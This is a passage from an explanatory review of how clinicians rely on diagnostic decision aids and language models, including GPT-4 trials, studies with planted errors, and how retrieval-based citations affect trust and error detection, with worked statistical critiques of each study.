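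0.1 × 8.4 − 0.9 × 3.0 ≈ −1.9 points

This rough calculation comes from an exploratory analysis, and the comparison between groups found no loss of accuracy on questions the AI got right. But the calculation suggests that a good tool should hedge mainly when it is likely to be wrong. Constant hedging could also discourage use, since the first-person group was less willing to use the system in future.

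### What is still untested among clinicians

The participants in these experiments were mostly lay people who couldn't easily recognize a wrong answer from its content. Doctors often can. In one study that Columbia DBMI describes, AI explanations made lay people more accurate in some cases and less accurate in others, while physicians' accuracy held steady. So we can't assume that a hedge would change a cardiologist's decision as much as a lay person's guess about a capital city.

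Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but notes that the studies in the review had not tested this directly. The review had a single author, who chose the studies selectively and excluded preprints, so it could have missed a relevant experiment.

Some experiments with doctors come close to isolating the effect of fluent language. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* discusses how vulnerable physicians are to a "fluency trap", but the trial it summarizes compared ChatGPT's advice with and without planted errors. The trial shows how wrong advice affects doctors, but not whether the same advice would have done less harm in a more hesitant tone. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomized the format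 of explanations given to radiologists. Changing the format can change what an explanation contains as well as how it sounds, so differences between formats may not be due to tone alone.

To test this directly, researchers could give doctors the same diagnosis and reasoning in either a confident or a hedged version of about the same length. Half the doctors might read that a patient "clearly has a pulmonary embolism" and half that he "may have a pulmonary embolism". Both versions would need to be right equally often, so that tone gave no clue to accuracy. The doctors would record their own diagnosis first, so the researchers could count how often doctors abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. Because some diagnoses would be deliberately wrong, the patients would have to be fictional.

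Such a trial would test the confidence heuristic but not processing fluency, because "I'm not sure, but it may be an embolism" is as easy to read as the confident version. To separate the two, researchers would also have to vary how smoothly the text reads, for example by presenting the same reasoning as polished paragraphs or as clumsy notes.

The trial would also have to be fairly large. Suppose doctors abandon a right answer 60% of the time when the wrong advice sounds confident, and 45% of the time when it is hedged. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

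(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² ≈ 170

decisions of this kind for each version, if all the decisions were independent. The dermatology study of 46 physicians, which didn't vary tone, produced only 48 in total.

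## What did clinicians do when earlier decision aids were wrong?

The experiments with doctors described so far don't show how much a language model's tone matters. Most decision aids that clinicians used before language models gave only an alert, a category or a score. Clinicians often followed these tools even when the output was wrong, so automation bias doesn't depend on fluent language.

### Too much reliance and too little

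*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed research on the problem from many fields, focusing on healthcare. It noted that decision support usually improved performance overall, but that people often failed to recognize the new errors it could introduce. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* says the review covered 74 papers and quotes its finding that automation bias "appears to be a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields".

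Many electrocardiogram machines print a short diagnosis, such as "atrial fibrillation" (an irregular heart rhythm). In one study that *Black Box Warning* describes, clinicians accepted about a quarter of the automated readings that wrongly gave this diagnosis, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants. In another, wrong alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall.

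Drug alerts are also the best-known example of the opposite problem, relying on a tool too little, because doctors override a large share of them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, lists dismissed alerts among the signs of this problem.

However, a high override rate doesn't prove under-reliance. Suppose a doctor sees 100 alerts, ten of which concern a real danger, and overrides 90. She may have followed the ten real warnings, or she may have followed ten false alarms and overridden every real warning. To find out which, researchers have to check whether each alert was justified for that patient.

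Sánchez cites an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had adopted before anyone tested it independently. Across 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who ignored every alert would usually have been right, but would have missed real sepsis in the other 12% of cases flagged.

The absence of an alert barely lowered the likelihood of sepsis, because the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes. The published figures imply that sepsis occurred in roughly 6.6% of all stays and 5.4% of stays without an alert. A doctor could therefore rely too little on the model's alerts and still be too reassured when there was no alert.

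### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

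The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The group sizes and average experience with mammograms come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Radiologists | Number | Mammography experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
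| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced readers were 60 percentage points less accurate with wrong suggestions than with right ones, but the experiment can't show how much of that gap came from wrong suggestions lowering their accuracy, because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. If these readers would have been right 60% of the time on their own, then right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. If they would have been right only 40% of the time, then right suggestions raised it by 40 points and wrong ones lowered it by 20.

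The system was also a simulation, and its errors were far more common than those of tools in clinical use, as Sánchez points out. With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced readers' accuracy would average

0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8 ≈ 62%

With 5% wrong, it would be about 77%, if they responded to each suggestion in the same way.

In practice, automation complacency might make radiologists check a more reliable tool less closely, particularly when they are multitasking or nearing the end of a shift, as *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes. However, the readings in the experiment had no consequences for patients, so the radiologists may have been less careful than they would be at work.

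In a smaller study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. Sánchez reports that on cases where the AI missed a cancer, median sensitivity (the share of cancers that a reader detected) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time. The missing prompts made readers perform worse than they did alone, but the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so these figures don't show how many cancers readers would miss in routine screening.

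### Advice labelled as human or AI

People also follow wrong advice from other people. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether the apparent source of advice matters. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant saw eight X-rays, each with a short case description and diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

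Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but the label made no significant difference to how often their diagnoses were right, so their stated distrust of AI didn't protect them from wrong advice. For the other doctors, the label made no significant difference to ratings or accuracy. Apparent automation bias may therefore be partly a general tendency to accept advice, especially when it arrives before the doctor has formed a view, as it did here.

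About 28% of radiologists gave the right diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice, and another 28% were wrong in both. Among the other doctors, 17% were right in both and 42% were wrong in both. Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who were wrong in both cases "susceptible", and conclude that individuals vary widely.

Two cases of wrong advice per doctor are too few to show that some doctors are distinctly gullible. The published shares imply that radiologists were right in about 50% of these cases. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of being right in each case, 25% would have been right in both and 25% wrong in both, which is close to the 28% observed. For the other doctors, who were right in about 38% of these cases, the same calculation predicts 14% right in both and 39% wrong in both. So there may be no distinct group of gullible doctors, and most doctors may follow wrong advice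 some of the time.

Both groups were significantly less confident in their diagnoses when those diagnoses were wrong, so some doctors probably had doubts that a well-timed warning could have strengthened.

### Deliberately biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how good and bad AI predictions affected the diagnoses of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from deliberately biased models.

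In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. About half the clinicians also saw a heat map, a coloured overlay on the chest X-ray that marked the areas the prediction was based on. For a biased model, the heat map might highlight low bone density, which is common in old age and unrelated to pneumonia.

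Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far the predictions changed this, in percentage points.

| Predictions | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased models | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps seemed to reduce the harm from biased predictions by about two points, but this difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Many clinicians evidently didn't recognize that a model was using the wrong part of the image, or didn't act on it.

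Biased predictions did almost four times as much harm as standard predictions did good. If a hospital's model gave standard predictions for most patients and biased ones for a share q, the gains and losses without heat maps would cancel out when

2.9 × (1 − q) = 11.3 × q

This gives a q of about 0.20, so a model that was biased for more than about a fifth of patients would make these clinicians less accurate on average, although it would still help them with the rest.

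### Does clinical experience protect against wrong advice?

Experienced clinicians seem to resist wrong advice better, but not reliably. Dratsch and colleagues' study included only five very experienced radiologists. When the aid's suggestion was wrong, they were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced radiologists, but they still chose the wrong category more than half the time.

Experience made a bigger difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans. In some scans, the AI marked harmless variations as aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings.

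In Gaube and colleagues' study, radiologists with more years of experience made more accurate diagnoses overall, but neither experience nor any other measured trait predicted who would be misled by wrong advice. Goddard and colleagues found conflicting evidence, according to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*. People relied less on technology as they gained experience and confidence in their own decisions, but growing familiarity with a tool could make them doubt their instincts and accept inaccurate information.

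Experience in a field probably helps because it gives a clinician an independent answer to compare with the tool's. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram study rated the AI's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2 out of 10. Given these beliefs, it was sensible for them to follow the AI. A cardiologist with 20 years' experience might be in a similar position when she asks a chatbot about a rash.

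### Do clinicians learn from patients' outcomes?

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians notice a tool's errors and adjust their trust as they use it. In two experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. The only information about each patient was a label, supposedly from an AI, that rated the patient's sensitivity to a new drug as high or low. The physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

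The labels made no difference to recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it was useless. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

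| Experiment and label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| First, lowly sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second, highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second, lowly sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Vinas and colleagues also asked physicians in the first experiment, but not the second, to rate the AI's reliability. The average rating was 3.65 out of 5, although the results physicians had just seen contradicted the AI's labels. These ratings didn't predict how often physicians gave the drug.

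In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the labels look right. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" ones. This gap arose because physicians gave an effective drug to fewer patients in the second group, but a physician who noticed only the totals would think the AI had sorted the patients correctly. To see the real cause, she would have had to compare recovery rates among treated patients, which were about 70% in both groups.

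Even that comparison would have been inconclusive for one physician, who would have had about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other. If each recovery was independent, chance alone would produce a gap of 14 points or more roughly a third of the time. So physicians had fairly weak grounds for rejecting the labels.

The ratings in the second experiment are harder to justify. A physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and a drug that deserved a rating near 50 would have produced an obvious difference between the two groups. Vinas and colleagues explain that when treatment and recovery are both frequent, the treatment can seem to cause the recovery even if it doesn't, because most treated patients get better.

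The task also differed from ordinary practice, where a doctor has the patient's history and test results and usually knows something about the disease. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI could have been reasonable without such knowledge, particularly as they hadn't told the physicians whether anyone had tested it. They add that doctors with research training might have been more inclined to question the labels.

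On the other hand, these physicians had better feedback than most doctors get. Suppose a doctor asks a tool ten questions a week and 5% of its answers are wrong, or one every two weeks. If she learns the outcome in a third of cases, she discovers about one error every six weeks, or nine a year. Nine errors spread over dozens of conditions would tell her very little about which kinds of answers to check.

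Experience can also make clinicians trust a tool too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes studies in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw a tool make errors, even though it was performing as well as expected. A doctor may stop using a good tool if she happens to see a serious error in her first week, or stop checking it if she sees none for a year.

The Epic Sepsis Model had the same problem on a much larger scale. Clinicians in hundreds of hospitals used it routinely, but each saw its alerts only one patient at a time. Its poor accuracy became clear only when researchers compared its alerts with what happened in tens of thousands of hospital stays.

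## How well do clinicians decide with a language model's help?

In experiments with written or simulated cases, clinicians with a language model generally did as well as or better than those without one. As with earlier decision aids, they did worse when its advice was wrong than when it was right. It is harder to tell whether they did worse with wrong advice than with no advice.

### Diagnosis with and without GPT-4

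*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when doctors get a chatbot but no training in how to use it. In late 2023, 50 US doctors, about half of them still in specialist training, had an hour to work through up to six written patient cases. All could use their normal references, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. The cases came from real patients and had never been made public, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training.

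For each vignette, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses and the findings for and against each. They then chose the most likely diagnosis and suggested up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which doctors had access to GPT-4.

Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the gain was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. Sánchez points out that this excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. The odds that the final diagnosis was at least partly correct were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, but the interval ran from 0.9 to 4.0, so the trial was too small to show whether GPT-4 improved the diagnoses themselves.

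Goh and colleagues also ran GPT-4 on its own, three times per vignette. Its median score was 92%, and after adjustment it scored 16 points higher than the doctors without GPT-4 (interval 2 to 30). Yet access to GPT-4 seems to have raised doctors' scores by only about two points.

### Did the doctors reject good advice?

One explanation is that doctors relied too little on the model. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy?* infers from the scores that many of the doctors disagreed with the model's diagnosis or disregarded it. A doctor who had already settled on pneumonia, for example, might have dismissed a correct suggestion of pulmonary embolism.

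The trial can't confirm this. Researchers need each doctor's first answer to calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR), and these doctors didn't record one before they opened ChatGPT. The published results also don't show how often GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis in the doctors' own chats.

GPT-4 may have given the doctors good answers less often than it did in the researchers' tests. The researchers refined their prompt over several attempts and submitted each vignette with its questions, while the doctors typed whatever they liked. A doctor who asked only for "causes of fever and a purple rash" would probably have got a weaker answer. Goh and colleagues suggest that this difference in prompting could explain the result, but they didn't test it. Doctors who used chatbots more than once a month scored 5 points higher with GPT-4, and the others scored half a point lower. This fits the explanation,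 but both confidence intervals were wide and included zero.

The scoring probably widened the gap too. The published rules appear to add up to 19 points per vignette: three for plausible diagnoses, 12 for the findings for and against them, two for the final diagnosis and two for the next steps. A doctor who got everything right but gave only half the findings would score 13 out of 19, or 68%. An answer with every finding but the wrong final diagnosis could score 17, or 89%. GPT-4 fills in every box, whereas a doctor with an hour for six vignettes may stop writing once she knows the answer. Jonathan Chen, the trial's senior author, told Stanford HAI that doctors who feel they have the diagnosis may not "waste time or space" explaining it.

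Some under-reliance seems likely, but the 16-point gap is a poor measure of it. The researchers saved the doctors' chats, so a better measure would be to count how often doctors submitted a different diagnosis when GPT-4 had named the right one.

### Management decisions

Diagnosis usually has a right answer, but the best treatment or test can depend on the patient's circumstances. If a scan happens to show a two-centimetre lump in the lung, an immediate biopsy may be best for a patient who is unlikely to return for follow-up, while repeat scans may be better for one who has only a short time to live.

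In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) tested decisions of this kind with 92 doctors and five vignettes. The doctors received each case in stages and couldn't change earlier answers after seeing new information. As before, half could use GPT-4 along with their usual references.

| Trial | Doctors without GPT-4 | Doctors with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone | Adjusted gain from access (95% interval) |
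|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 2 points (−4 to 8) |
| Management (mean score) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) |

The management scores look low because the marking scheme gave points for every answer an expert panel considered reasonable. The trial's preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), explains that a score of 40% on such a scheme does not indicate a pass or a fail.

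This time the doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone. But the graders didn't deduct points for wrong answers, so listing more suggestions could raise a score but not lower it. When the researchers adjusted for the length of the answers, the gain from using GPT-4 fell from 6.5 points to 3.7, which was still statistically significant. Length may account for about 40% of the gain, although some answers may have been longer because the doctors had thought of more.

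The extra suggestions don't seem to have been dangerous. In an exploratory analysis, graders judged that 7.7% of answers from the group with GPT-4 could cause severe harm, compared with 7.5% from the group without it.

Doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. The researchers suggest that using it may have helped partly by giving the doctors a "time out" to think again about the patient. Adjusting for time still left a gain of 5.4 points. To test the idea better, the researchers propose asking another group to pause and consider alternatives without a language model.

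GPT-4 may not help much more with management than with diagnosis. The gains in the two trials differ by 4.5 points, and the published intervals imply a 95% interval for that difference of roughly −3 to 12. This comparison is rough because the trials used different scales, but chance could easily have produced the difference. The management trial also included some questions about diagnosis, and GPT-4 raised scores on those by 12.1 points, about twice the gain on management questions. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, lists the task, the available information, the scoring and the way doctors used the model as possible reasons for the trials' different results.

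### Advice with planted errors

Neither trial shows what doctors do when the model is wrong, because the researchers didn't control what the model told the doctors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) controlled the advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could read advice from GPT-4o.

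Half the doctors received GPT-4o's unaltered advice, which the researchers describe as error-free. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, specified subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
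|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The 76.1% is an average over vignettes with right and wrong advice. If the second group did as well as the first on the three vignettes with right advice, its accuracy on the other three was

2 × 76.1 − 90.5 ≈ 62%

With the larger adjusted difference, the same calculation gives about 54%. So the doctors probably resisted the wrong advice more often than not, but they were right far less often than doctors with good advice. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted GPT-4o's suggestions, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the averages.

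As in the mammogram experiment, all the participants received advice, so the trial doesn't show that the flawed advice made the doctors worse than they would have been alone. If they would have diagnosed only 62% of the three flawed vignettes correctly without help, the wrong advice did no harm on average, and the whole gap between the groups came from good advice that the second group didn't get. To support their conclusion that flawed advice degrades diagnostic performance by causing automation bias, Qazi and colleagues would need a third group that diagnosed the same vignettes without AI.

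Errors in half the vignettes are also far more than a good tool would make. If the doctors responded to each piece of advice in the same way but only 5% of it was wrong, their first diagnosis would be correct in

0.95 × 90.5 + 0.05 × 62 ≈ 89%

of cases, only about 1.4 points below the result with flawless advice. The true loss could be larger if doctors checked a more reliable tool less closely.

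Nor can the trial tell whether the training helped. All 44 doctors had completed it, so 20 hours clearly didn't make them immune, but untrained doctors might have done worse. (A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an added prompt to doctors as a remedy.)

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object that wrong information from any source, including a colleague, would have a similar effect. If they are right, "automation bias" is the wrong name for the effect, because the doctors weren't deferring to a machine in particular.

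The X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues supports them, because the label on the advice made no significant difference to accuracy. Qazi's trial had no such comparison, which it could have made by giving another group the same flawed paragraphs under a colleague's name.

The objection is more about what causes the errors than how much they matter. A patient who gets the wrong drug is no better off if a colleague's advice would have led to the same mistake. A hospital also has to consider scale, because one colleague advises on a few patients a day, while every doctor in the building could be using the same faulty tool.

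### An assistant that listens to the consultation

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) came closer to separating a tool's influence from errors doctors would have made anyway. Thirteen Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o, using deliberately difficult cases. In 140 of the 260 consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and further questions to ask. The doctors worked without it in the other 120.

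The doctors submitted up to three diagnoses per patient. After adjustment, the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a gain of 12.3 percentage points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). The right diagnosis was listed first in 57.0% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations with the assistant took about 35 seconds longer.

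The gain might be smaller in an ordinary clinic, because the doctors in this study couldn't look anything up in either condition. The researchers' listed affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

The software generated suggestions in every consultation but hid them in the unassisted ones. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% of the time if not. Doctors made these matching errors about 70% as often without seeing the suggestion, so a match alone doesn't show that the software caused the error. The 17-point difference may be over-reliance, but its interval runs from −2.7 to 36.8 points, so the study doesn't settle whether the software caused any of these errors.

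In an exploratory analysis, doctors with the assistant were 43.9 points more accurate than unassisted doctors on the hardest quarter of cases and 7.7 points less accurate on the easiest quarter. This pattern is plausible, but Cusacovich and colleagues defined a hard case as one that the unassisted doctors in the same study often got wrong. If those doctors did badly on a case partly by chance, the doctors with the assistant would look better on it even if the assistant had no effect. The researchers acknowledge this problem.

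### Rare blood diseases

A language model could be most useful for diseases that a doctor has rarely seen. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital five real admission records each. The doctors diagnosed each case alone, again after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and a third time after reading the model's reasoning.

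The model's suggestions significantly improved the diagnoses of recently trained doctors and of senior doctors who were not blood specialists. Blood specialists, who had done better to begin with, did not improve significantly. Reading its reasoning as well did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnoses further overall.

In this study, the model's list sometimes left out the right diagnosis, though nobody had planted errors. After such a list, which the researchers call "biased", the odds that a doctor's answer would stay the same or get worse were about 46 times as high as after a list that included the right diagnosis. The interval runs from 6 to 5,868, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

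This result is weaker evidence of harm than it seems, because it counts unchanged answers together with worse ones. A doctor can't pick the right diagnosis from a list that doesn't contain it, so biased lists would have produced less improvement even if they had misled nobody. Counting how often doctors gave up a correct first answer would be more informative.

### How live care differs

None of these trials measured patient outcomes. In a vignette, someone has already chosen which facts to include, whereas a doctor with a real patient has to gather the facts and decide which to type into the model. She may also be interrupted, or have to act before the test results arrive.

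These differences could make a model's errors more or less harmful in practice than in studies. A tired doctor may check the model's answer less carefully than a study volunteer would. But she can examine the patient again, ask a colleague or change the treatment the next day, and she knows that a mistake could hurt someone.

Live care also makes over-reliance harder to measure, because researchers can't ethically plant dangerous errors in advice about real patients. They would have to wait for the tool to make its own. If 5% of its answers were wrong, and doctors had first been right in 60% of those cases, 1,000 consultations would include only

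1,000 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 30

in which a doctor could abandon a right answer for a wrong one. The researchers would also need to record each doctor's first answer and establish the correct diagnosis, which for some patients becomes clear only months later.

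## Do explanations and citations help clinicians catch errors?

Many tools now give a reason or a source with the answer, in the hope that doctors will compare the reason with the patient's case or read the source themselves. Physicians interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said that checking a model's references gave them a sense of security, and one used the AI search tool Perplexity because it cites its sources. In experiments, though, explanations and citations have often made both right and wrong advice more persuasive.

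### Why a wrong answer can come with a convincing reason

A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates an answer, and an explanation that follows a diagnosis will tend to support it. Suppose a doctor reads in the model's output that her patient with chest pain probably has acute coronary syndrome because he has severe pain, is sweating and has a history of high blood pressure. These three findings are accurate, but they also fit a torn aorta. If he has one, she could check every statement in the explanation and find no mistake. The explanation would expose the error only if it included something that helps distinguish the two conditions, such as whether the pain spreads to his back or whether his blood pressure differs between his arms.

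Even when a model reasons before it answers, the explanation it displays may not reflect how it reached the diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can misrepresent how a model reached its decision, so they are of little help in checking it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier study by Umerenkov and colleagues, which found that explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained errors.

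### How a tool finds and cites its sources

Many tools that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt before the model answers. One example is CORA, the tool in the dermatology study of 46 physicians. Chanda and colleagues built its database from 72 European guidelines, a standard dermatology textbook and 7,936 case reports. They divided the text into passages and converted each one into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar numbers. CORA then handles a question in five steps:

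1. A language model plans the search and may split the question into two or three narrower ones.
2. The software converts the query into numbers in the same way and retrieves the 50 passages that match it most closely.
3. The language model judges whether these passages contain enough information. If they don't, it rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds in total.
4. Another model ranks the passages, and the ten best go into the prompt, each with an identifying number.
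5. The answering model, under instructions to use only these passages, gives its answer and lists the numbers of the passages it used.

Retrieval can make a model more accurate, especially a weak one. On multiple-choice questions, it raised the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 76.9% to 85.5%, but raised GPT-5's accuracy only from 92.7% to 93.0%. On questions drawn from case reports too recent to be in the training data, Gemma 3 rose from 37.5% to 60.2% and GPT-5 from 77.1% to 80.5%. These figures cover only the questions for which the software classified the retrieved information as sufficient, which were less than half of each set.

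A citation isn't a reliable record of where an answer came from. The model generates the passage numbers as text, just as it generates the answer, and may cite a passage that had little influence on the answer. The search also retrieves passages on a similar subject, and a passage can be about the right disease and drug without supporting the claim.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. Suppose a tool recommends an anticoagulant for the man with chest pain and cites a guideline on acute coronary syndrome. The guideline exists and recommends anticoagulants for that condition, but it can't show that this patient has it. If the tool has misdiagnosed him, a doctor can open the link, confirm the treatment recommendation, and still miss the error.

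*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) describes SourceCheckup, a method for checking at scale whether sources support claims. It splits an answer into separate medical facts and looks for each one in the cited source. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, SourceCheckup showed that answers with valid links could still contain unsupported statements, even when the model used retrieval.

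### Do citations raise trust regardless of their quality?

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), people saw a chatbot's answers with no citations, one or five, some relevant and others random. They reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations reported less trust, but the researchers only recorded who checked, so people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

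Citations have raised clinicians' trust too. Rajashekar, Shin and colleagues (2024) found this in *Human-Algorithmic Interaction Using a Large Language Model-Augmented Artificial Intelligence Clinical Decision Support*, a study in which physicians and medical students used a language model to manage simulated patients with bleeding in the upper gut. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes software that links each claim in an answer to a guideline passage, and cites a randomized study in which this kind of display substantially raised clinicians' trust.

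More trust helps only if the answers are trustworthy, and clinicians may not be good judges of that. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians' satisfaction with answers to complex medical questions did not correlate with the objective quality of the citations.

### What physicians did with CORA's citations

Chanda and colleagues measured decisions instead of trust. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. The physicians rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. CORA, which ran on the open model Llama-4 Scout, gave only the letter of its chosen option, so no fluent explanation could persuade them. The software highlighted the relevant sentences in each passage and hid the name of the guideline or textbook, so that physicians would judge the text rather than the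 source's reputation.

Overall, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table shows how this depended on whether they thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer. The middle column is relative AI reliance (RAIR) and the last is relative self-reliance (RSR).

| Did the physician see a supporting passage? | CORA right, physician first wrong: switched to the right answer | CORA wrong, physician first right: kept the right answer |
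|---|---|---|
| Yes | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who saw support were more than twice as likely to accept a correction, but they usually gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong. (They abandoned 17 right answers in the cases covered by the last column. The other six came from cases where CORA had agreed with them.)

Apparent support was a reasonable sign that CORA's answer was right. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians saw support for its answer and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. But these percentages imply that 11 of its 24 wrong answers appeared to have support, so a doctor who double-checked only the answers that seemed unsupported would have missed nearly half of the errors.

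Physicians also seem to have been too sceptical when they saw no support. They kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong, but they failed to switch in 33 of the 50 cases where CORA was right and they were wrong. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of all decisions, so copying it every time would have scored about five points higher than the physicians did.

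The most striking result is based on small counts, so the true size of the difference is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of keeping a right answer runs from 17% to 53% with apparent support and from 79% to 100% without it. These intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

A more serious problem is that nobody randomized the support. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician whom the answer had already persuaded may have rated its sources more favorably. Prior knowledge could also link the ratings to resistance, because a physician who knew the subject well would be more likely both to keep her right answer and to notice that a passage didn't support CORA's answer. According to the paper's abstract, resistance to wrong answers "fell" from 92% to 34.8%, which suggests a causal effect that the study can't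 establish.

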